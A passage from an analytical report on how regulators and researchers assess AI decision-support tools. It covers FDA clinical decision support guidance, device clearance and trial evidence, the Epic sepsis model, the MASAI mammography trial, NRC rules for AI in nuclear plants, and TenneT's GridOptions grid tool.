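4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which products the FDA intends to regulate.

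The first two criteria separate raw data from reported findings. A program that measures a nodule on a CT scan is a device, whereas one that works from the radiologist's written report of the nodule may not be. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. Software that advises patients or their carers never qualifies for the exemption, because the third criterion covers only health professionals.

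AI that reads images is therefore a medical device, however well its output is explained. Whether software that works from medical records is also a device depends mostly on whether a doctor can independently review each piece of its advice. If the doctor can, the law doesn't require a regulator to examine the product. Bainbridge's objection applies here. If a hospital buys software because its advice is better than its doctors' own judgment, those doctors may not be able to tell whether the advice is sound.

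### What the doctor must be able to see

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose four things:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they must be
- in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
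- for each patient, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The description of the data should let doctors judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The study results should show any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. Developers can put most of this in a manual, but the facts about the individual patient have to appear with the advice. The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the details most important to the decision to come first.

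One of the FDA's examples shows how strict the disclosure requirement can be. A program reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly labelled its purpose, users and outputs. The doctor has plenty of time to review the list. The FDA still classifies the program as a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed which information it takes from the records, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. A company can withhold this information, but its program must then go through FDA review.

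The criterion covers what doctors are able to review, but they might not review it. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and it sets no minimum accuracy. A developer could therefore disclose everything on the list without anyone having measured *c*, the share of the software's errors that its users catch.

It is also unclear how a large language model could meet the criterion. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how it will treat products such as medical chatbots for clinicians. A chatbot can cite a guideline, but the doctor cannot tell from the citation whether the chatbot based its answer on that guideline.

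### When there is no time to check

The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the independent-review criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that automation bias gets worse under urgency. Its paired examples show where time changes the result:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA continues to regulate the software as a device |
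|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

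The two cardiovascular tools have the same functionality, and both use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for strain on the heart. With the long-term prediction, a doctor can check the inputs, look up the studies and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide immediately whether to admit the patient. The FDA treats similar software differently according to how much time the user has to catch a mistake.

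The boundary between these cases is unclear because, as Covington notes, the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA counts a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical but gives no number of hours or days. A developer whose software predicts a heart attack within the next two weeks would have to guess whether it counts as time-critical.

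The previous guidance, from 2022, excluded time-critical software under the third criterion, and critics objected that the law contains no such condition. The FDA now ties the exclusion to independent review, where it fits better, but the practical effect is much the same. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, disputes the evidence for the exclusion. It points out that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its worry about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. That citation is thin, but later trials of physicians who received wrong AI advice give the FDA better support. Urgent software classed as a device can still be used, but somebody other than the user has to look at the evidence first.

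### When the software gives only one answer

Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device rules, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include the long-term cardiovascular tool and a program that recommends a specific antibiotic.

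Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that such software is technically still a regulated product, so the FDA could return to its old position without any change in the law. According to the National Law Review, the agency staunchly defended several of its stricter readings when it rejected a petition in January 2025, then relaxed some of them a year later. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change "a bit confusing" because software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion as written.

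The main argument for loosening the old rule is that it made software worse. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the rule forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" into their tools even where guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. If a guideline names one drug for a particular patient, listing two inferior drugs below it only gives the doctor more to read. A list also doesn't guarantee that a busy doctor will think about the choice, because they can accept the top item as easily as a single recommendation. Some critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, also argued that the FDA had imposed conditions that Congress never wrote into the law.

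The first argument against it is that, in practice, the developer decides whether only one option is appropriate, and Covington notes that the FDA gives no method for deciding. If the developer is wrong about a patient, the doctor no longer sees the alternatives that might have exposed the mistake. The doctor may also anchor on a single recommendation. In the FDA's antibiotic example, the software considers the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The example does not mention allergies or kidney function, so the doctor would have to remember to check them.

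The FDA's leniency toward software that gives a single recommendation is easier to defend when the software applies a published guideline, which a doctor can look up, than when it is a statistical model whose one answer is a prediction. The FDA could have answered both objections by allowing a single recommendation only if the software shows which alternatives it rejected and why.

### Clearance by "substantial equivalence"

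Most software regulated as a medical device reaches the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer names a similar product already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not make the new product less safe or effective. For example, the maker of new software that marks lung nodules could compare its results with those of an earlier nodule detector on a set of stored scans.

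Two other routes demand more than 510(k). De Novo review, for new kinds of low-risk and moderate-risk devices, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices, requires clinical evidence. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), only 20 through De Novo review and 3 through premarket approval.

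A 510(k) comparison involves some testing but need not include a prospective trial, which follows patients from the moment doctors start using the device. The nodule detector can pass without anyone finding out whether radiologists who use it miss fewer cancers or whether patients live longer. Its results on stored scans may also not hold at a hospital with different scanners and patients.

A weak predicate can also affect later products. In a hypothetical example, each new detector finds 1 percentage point fewer nodules than its predicate, and reviewers consider each difference too small to matter. After six generations, the newest detector finds 6 points fewer than the original. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from products that contained no AI.

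The procedure is defensible for modest tools. If software only measures the volume of an organ, a careful comparison with existing software may be enough, and a trial with thousands of patients would be excessive. The procedure becomes harder to defend as the software's advice has more influence on treatment. Devices also change after clearance, and a manufacturer can agree some updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

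### Counting the trials

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for public evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers took the devices from the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by American radiologists, and removed duplicates. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, and checked the trials by hand. They also searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for publications linked to the trials and for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

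| Evidence the researchers found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial of patient outcomes, such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the trials. Trials were more common for heart devices, covering 12 of 126. Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint. Twenty-five enrolled 500 people or fewer, and industry sponsored 32. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients.

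The count probably misses some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not read every FDA summary in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. A university can also test a device that is already on sale, and the manufacturer's earlier summary will not mention that trial. The researchers classified each trial by its primary endpoint, so the three exclude any trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary measure. The count of 34 prospective trials may also be too high, because the detailed results list four of them as retrospective, although the abstract calls them all prospective.

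The 0.2 per cent figure is a share of all the devices. The researchers did not sort them by risk or compare them with devices that contain no AI. Nobody would expect a mortality trial for software that sharpens an image, so not all of the other 99.8 per cent should have had one.

### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

Researchers read the public FDA summaries for the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. They found no study design for 47 per cent of the devices, no sample size for 53 per cent and no patient demographics for 96 per cent. Only six summaries included data from a randomised trial, and three included patient outcomes.

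Another group scored 1,012 summaries, covering devices up to December 2024, on 17 aspects of transparency about how the developer built the model and how well it performs. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA published principles of good machine-learning practice in 2021. For more than half of the devices, the summaries included no measure of performance. Another review, described by Hayes (2025) in *Study*, covered 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 56 per cent of them at the time of clearance.

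These reviews draw on the same FDA list and largely cover the same products, so they are not independent samples. Each found that about half of the devices had no clinical study that an outsider could find.

Problems after clearance look rarer. In the review of 691 devices, 36 had reported adverse events, with 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices that linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, about 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled products lacked clinical validation.

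Recalls, however, are a poor measure of whether AI advice is right. The reasons given in the 691-device study include short battery life and a faulty locking mechanism on a scanner, which have nothing to do with the advice. Wrong advice is also harder to report than a flat battery. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, people might not connect the later diagnosis with the software.

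### What missing evidence proves

A device with no public trial may still work, and the FDA may have had evidence for it when it approved it. Manufacturers may hold unpublished validation studies, and the FDA can monitor devices in ways that outsiders cannot see. *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes the auditors as saying that the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep".

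It does show that hospitals cannot check most of these products themselves. A buyer who wants to know whether a nodule detector works on patients like theirs often cannot find out who was in the test or how large it was. There is also very little public evidence that AI devices as a group save lives. Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that clearance is "the beginning of due diligence, not the end", and suggested that buyers ask the seller for the trial's registration number and main endpoint, and ask whether its patients resemble their own and whom it excluded. A third of the radiology trials and 42 per cent of the heart trials excluded pregnant women, although emergency departments treat them.

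Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require more evidence in stages: tests on diverse stored data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and trials of at least 2,000 people afterwards. They acknowledge that software changes so fast that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The cost would also fall hardest on small companies, whose investors reward clearance more than evidence of benefit.

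### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Under the FDA's current guidance, software is a medical device if it analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raises an alert, because its output is specific and supports an urgent decision.

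Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021, when it was already in wide use. According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67 per cent, and generated alerts for 18 per cent of all 38,455 hospitalisations.

Those numbers are enough to work out how many false alerts staff faced for each true one:

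- Hospitalisations with an alert: 18% of 38,455 ≈ 6,920
- True alerts: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- False alerts: 6,920 − 843 ≈ 6,080
- False alerts per true alert: 6,080 ÷ 843 ≈ 7

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have missed two cases for every one the model found. The model did better than chance, since it flagged 18 per cent of hospitalisations and caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, whereas flagging the same share at random would have caught 18 per cent.

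The number of false alerts also depends on how common the disease is. Let *p* be the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the share of them that the model flags, and *f* the share of other patients that it flags by mistake. Then

false alerts per true alert = *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p*).

At Michigan, *p* was about 0.066, *s* was 0.33 and *f* was about 0.17, which again gives 7 false alerts for each true one. In a hospital where only 2 per cent of patients have sepsis, the same model with the same *s* and *f* would produce about 25. A nurse there would have good reason to stop taking the alerts seriously, and might then dismiss a true one.

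Seven false alerts for every true one can be acceptable, because a quick bedside check is a small burden compared with the harm of an untreated case. The number of cases the model missed is more serious, because staff who expect an alert may be slower to suspect sepsis without one.

Epic had reported better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, according to one of the Michigan researchers, Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by identifying patients whose doctors did not need the warning.

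### What followed at Epic

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They ran the first version silently for comparison.

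They used the AUROC to measure how well each version ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the other comparisons, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases. The last row is calculated from their figures.

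| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that really involved sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| False alerts per true alert, counting each visit once | 6 to 13 | 3 to 7 |

Version 2 was better at every site, but staff still face many false alerts. The table counts each visit once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

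The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or receive many more alerts than it expected. The 60 per cent figure also overstates how well the model performs. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and applying this rule at Michigan excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the test. The model gave a usable early warning in only about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there.

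The true performance could be better or worse than these figures, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order them, it could help to create the diagnosis it was scored against. If the model flagged a real case that nobody treated, the researchers counted it as a false alarm.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. The study tested the model's predictions. It did not measure whether either version reduces deaths, or how often nurses and doctors respond to true alerts and recognise false ones.

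### The MASAI mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Lund University, tested whether AI could safely reduce that work by randomly assigning 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

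Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* repeats the researchers' earlier findings that the AI group had 29 per cent more cancers detected and 44 per cent less reading work. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the rate of false positives was no higher. Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

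The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet* in January, therefore concentrate on interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. Some are tumours that the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This result was "non-inferior", meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance.

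The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be chance, but several headlines went further and announced that AI cuts these cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to almost a fifth more. The AI group also had 16 per cent fewer invasive interval cancers, 21 per cent fewer large ones and 27 per cent fewer of the more aggressive subtypes. These differences are encouraging because they all point the same way, but they rest on even smaller numbers.

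If AI-supported reading misses no more cancers and cuts the reading by 44 per cent, radiologists can spend the time saved on other patients. That would be a reason to use the software even without the 12 per cent figure. In comments published by AJMC, a US health care journal, Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

Unlike tests of the Epic model, the trial also compared two ways of running a screening service, including the people involved. Most women in the AI group had only one radiologist, who could have been too easily reassured by a low score. If that had led to many missed tumours, some would have appeared among the interval cancers. The researchers did not need to measure *e*, the software's error rate, or *c* separately, since the interval cancers reflect their combined effect. The interval cancers cannot show how radiologists will behave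 after ten years with the software, and the trial was too short to establish whether fewer women die.

Screening suits this kind of trial because reading a mammogram is less urgent than treating sepsis, but randomised trials are possible in urgent care too. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised study, published in 2022, of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department. Widespread adoption is probably a bigger obstacle than urgency, because once hundreds of hospitals have switched a tool on, few have a reason to switch it off for half their patients.

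Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that MASAI tested one product, version 1.7.0 of Transpara, in one country. A clinic that buys the software today may receive a later version, and its radiologists may not normally read every mammogram twice. England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It should be large enough to show whether a difference as small as the one in Sweden is real, if the researchers follow the women long enough to count their interval cancers.

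## What is required of AI in nuclear plants and power grids, and how far is it met?

The MASAI researchers chose to test radiologists and software together. Nuclear regulators expect the whole control room to be tested together with its operators, whether or not it contains AI. To license a new reactor design in the United States, a company has to show that operators can run the plant safely with the displays, alarms and procedures it has designed.

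### How the NRC judges a control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its human-factors reviews on principles that date from the aftermath of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, by NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), describes the main steps. The examples below use a hypothetical AI aid that reads a flood of alarms and suggests the likely fault.

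1. The company writes a concept of operations, which sets out how the plant will run and what people will do. The aid should appear here, not as a late addition.
2. It lists the functions that keep the plant safe and decides whether people, automation or passive features will perform each one. For the aid, it has to settle who is responsible for the diagnosis.
3. It analyses what operators must perceive, decide and do. They might need to see the readings behind the suggested fault, for instance.
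4. It designs the displays and alarms, which NRC staff can compare with the criteria in a guideline called NUREG-0700.
5. In integrated system validation, operators work through realistic normal and abnormal scenarios. Evaluators check whether workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits.

The fifth step tests people and system together, but it may not measure *c*, the share of the aid's errors that operators catch. To measure it, the company would have to include scenarios in which the aid is wrong, such as one where it identifies a pump as the source of a leak that is elsewhere.

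Under Part 53, a rule for advanced reactors that the NRC finalised in 2026, the depth of the review depends partly on whether a plant can handle an accident by itself or needs its operators to act. NRC staff concentrate on designs where safety depends most on people, or where the automation or staffing is new. The NRC is updating its guidance on changes to important human actions and is still deciding what guidance it needs for autonomous operation.

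### Where the rules do not fit AI

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis, which covered more than 500 regulatory guides. These guides describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations and are often more detailed than the regulations themselves. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 of them had potential gaps, in eight categories:

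| Category | The problem |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guides assume that a person acts, where AI might |
| Special computations | They give too little help in judging calculations made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI may need extra tests before start-up, including tests of malfunctions and cybersecurity |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | They protect people in the control room, who might no longer be there |
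| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | They assume that people do the routine checks; this category contains the most guides |
| Software for safety-related applications | They are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | They reserve some tasks for certified professionals, whom AI advisers might assist or replace |
| Training and human-factors engineering | It is unclear whether operators must train for functions that AI performs, or whether AI needs a switch for handing control back |

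The regulations themselves caused fewer problems. Most require an action to be completed but do not require a person to do it. They also leave the method of calculation open, with exceptions such as models of emergency core cooling, which must be based on physics.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its framework as "generally sufficient" on its website. The site now uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI", following an executive order of September 2026. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, was slightly more cautious in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), calling the regulations "fairly flexible enough" but saying that verifying explainability was "a little more nuanced".

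Flexible rules allow a company to propose AI but don't specify what evidence to submit. Dennis acknowledged in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the NRC can easily tell whether an application is complete.

The analysis also focused mainly on places where AI would replace a person. A tool that only advises avoids most of these conflicts, because a person still performs the test or opens the valve. This satisfies the rule even if the person follows the tool's advice without checking it.

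The institute recommended new general guides on matters such as data quality, testing for rare events and fail-safe design. An NRC working group then considered nine options. Dennis reported in September 2025 that the group preferred various forms of guidance, including a single guide for all AI. Its least preferred options included new regulations, leaving everything unchanged and relying on industry standards. The group suggested beginning with particular uses, such as online monitoring of equipment. In March 2026 the NRC presented a draft report on a tabletop exercise. According to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the exercise concerned machine learning for monitoring the condition of equipment. The first detailed guidance will therefore probably concern maintenance rather than advice to operators.

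### What AI does in plants today

AI spread quickly through American nuclear plants in 2026. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the product launched in August, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). It helps staff find relevant material in decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance, as Patel (2026) explains in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*

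Other uses are at different stages. At an NRC workshop, companies described predictive maintenance and tools for managing the reactor core, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that two firms are adding AI to operator training simulators. National laboratories are working with Microsoft on automatic reactor control, according to Larson's (2026) *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*.

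| Use | Main user | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Searching experience and guidance | Engineers and other staff | In use |
| Monitoring equipment and planning maintenance | Engineers | In use and under development |
| Managing the reactor core | Engineers | Tools presented by suppliers |
| Simulator training and analysis | Trainers and trainees | Being added |
| Filtering alarms or diagnosing faults | Control-room operators | Research |
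| Automatic reactor control | Operators, as supervisors | Research |

None of the uses in the first four rows gives operators live advice on how to run a reactor. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory review, *Status report on regulatory criteria*, also found that plants were using AI for work unrelated to safety functions.

Whether an AI assistant supports office work or gives live advice depends on how people use it. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) defines the control loop as everything that directly influences the plant in real time, including the operators. An engineer who searches past incidents to improve a procedure is outside the loop and has time to read the original reports. If an operator asks the same assistant about a fault in progress, it becomes an advisory system inside the loop, and the evidence that justified its use in the office is no longer enough. A plant therefore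 needs rules on who may consult such an assistant, and when.

Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, writes that researchers have yet to settle whether a language model advising on the state of the plant should offer possible causes or a final diagnosis, and whether it would have to be right every time. Bye contrasts AI that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. If both figures referred to single uses, the AI's failure rate would be about 60,000 times too high.

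Testing alone could hardly establish such a low rate. Suppose a system passes *n* independent, realistic tests without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in *k* uses, engineers need roughly

*n* = 3 × *k*.

For one failure in a million uses, that means three million perfect tests, and more after any failure or significant update.

### Resting the safety claim on conventional protection

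The usual approach is to avoid relying on the AI for safety. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. The regulators suggest that confidence may have to come from the surrounding architecture. A conventional system can limit the AI's outputs to a safe range, and a separate protection system can shut the reactor down if something still goes wrong. In Bye's terms, the safety claim then rests on the traditional systems rather than the AI.

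This argument is strong when engineers can define a safe range in advance. If an AI controller can only move a valve between two harmless positions, nobody has to prove that it always chooses the better one. Advice is harder to confine, because an operator can act on a wrong diagnosis in many ways, and the right response may sometimes be to do nothing.

The architecture also leaves several routes to harm open. One is a rise in how often the protection system has to work. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which in turn trips the reactor. If *d* is the number of times a year that the protection system must act, and *q* is the chance that it fails each time, then

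failures of protection per year = *d* × *q*.

Suppose *q* is one in 100,000 and poor maintenance advice raises *d* from 0.5 to 1.5. The expected failure rate triples, from 5 to 15 per million years of operation, even though the protection system is as reliable as before. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how an AI tool classed as unrelated to safety can still affect safety.

Maintenance advice can also leave hidden faults that appear only in an emergency. The regulators warn of common-cause failures, in which one mistake by an AI system installed at several reactors may affect them all.

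Operators may also fail to notice AI errors. Some plants need operators to act during an accident, so their judgement matters even with automatic shutdown. The regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and compare instruments, which makes faults fairly easy to spot. Operators cannot check a black box this way, and they are no longer an effective backup if they grow complacent. The regulators suggest alarms for questionable AI performance and training in recognising AI failures.

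Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", keeping operators alert by giving them good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to judge each piece. Deliberately misleading the operators of a live reactor would be very hard to justify, but the method would be reasonable in a training simulator, where it would also provide an estimate of *c*.

For now, a company that wants an AI aid in the control room would have to build its own case. The regulators say no specific standard covers this use. They expect the company to identify the nearest existing standards, work out where they do not fit, and find ways to manage the remaining risk. Their paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

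### GridOptions at TenneT

Grid operators already receive AI advice. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, uses GridOptions to prevent congestion, which occurs when a line carries more power than it safely can. An overloaded line can trigger further failures and eventually a blackout.

The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and recommends switching actions at substations. These actions change how lines connect, which reroutes some of the power. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that, according to results from GridOptions, even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

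Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded operators as they used it. They divide the work into 20 small steps, which form three stages:

1. The operator decides to check the next day for congestion, opens the tool and chooses which forecast data to use.
2. The operator looks at what will happen under the default plan, finds the congested hours, and checks which lines will be overloaded and by how much.
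3. The operator adds the tool's alternative strategies to the table, compares them and picks the most promising. After checking the line loads under that strategy, the operator opens a drawing of the substation to see exactly what to switch.

The operator makes every decision and arranges the switching, for instance by telephone. The operator also studies the problem before seeing the proposed solutions, which makes anchoring on one of them less likely.

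Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. That is reasonable for a familiar plan, but an operator who habitually skips the drawing might miss an unusual action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that the tool could alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before. They would also like operators to be able to enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which would give operators some of the practice that Bainbridge thought advice takes away.

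### What the evaluation measured

The evaluation covered all eight people who used GridOptions at the time, all of them senior operators. Each had an individual session in the control room, answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Three later returned for more open tasks and filled in questionnaires on workload and usability.

| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
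|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed all 11 tasks without help. Two others asked about the substation drawings, and the remaining two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The group had little experience of AI and was neutral about relying on it, but was generally positive about its potential.

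These results show that operators could find the right information in GridOptions and follow the intended route through it. But the task score does not measure whether they made better decisions about the grid, and nobody compared their performance with and without the tool.

The scores from three people also need to be interpreted cautiously. Viebahn and colleagues picked two of them for doing best in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. This would tend to make the tool look easier to use. A workload score of zero for all three suggests the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference.

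The largest omission is that the test included no situations in which the AI proposed a less than ideal solution. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say that a more stressful situation might also produce different results. They also did not measure situation awareness, which fell with AI advice in the formaldehyde plant experiment. GridOptions presents several options with evidence for and against each, and its developers expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but the evaluation did not test it.

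### From one-way advice to a dialogue

The developers also want operators to be able to respond to the tool. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes the tool's current help as one-way. The AI gives operators information and recommendations, but they cannot tell it, for example, to leave one substation as it is and search again.

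Koster and colleagues asked operators at TenneT to think aloud in two control-room sessions. They found that decisions depended heavily on how much time was available and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the weather forecasts may disagree. As the moment approaches, the forecasts improve and the time runs out. The researchers therefore propose three ways of working:

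| | Day ahead | Later, within the day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Operator's part | Compares forecasts and looks for patterns | Weighs cost against risk and fixes parts of the plan | Limits the search to the affected area |
| AI's part | Finds plans for different forecasts | Searches again around the operator's choices | Quickly finds ways to relieve the overload |
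| Result | Several families of plans | A set of plans to adopt in stages | One plan |

In one scenario, a line or other part of the grid fails unexpectedly, and the operator gives the AI less than five minutes to find a remedy. In another, the operator likes one substation change but sees that some congestion remains. The operator keeps that change, asks for a second to go with it, and has the system warn them if a new forecast makes the plan less effective.

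Such exchanges would involve the operator in building the plan instead of only choosing from a list. The real-time version is riskier because it narrows the options to one plan when there is least time to check it. An operator could also rule out the best solution by setting the wrong limits. The proposals are designs for a prototype, and Koster and colleagues have not yet reported testing whether they improve operators' decisions.

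### AI4REALNET has test plans but few operator results

Both GridOptions studies acknowledge funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027.

The project has prepared for much broader trials. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios by September 2025. Some of the project's software simulates failures and cyberattacks to test how well an AI system copes and recovers. It also has protocols for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience. The report gives no results from trials in which operators used the new AI assistants.

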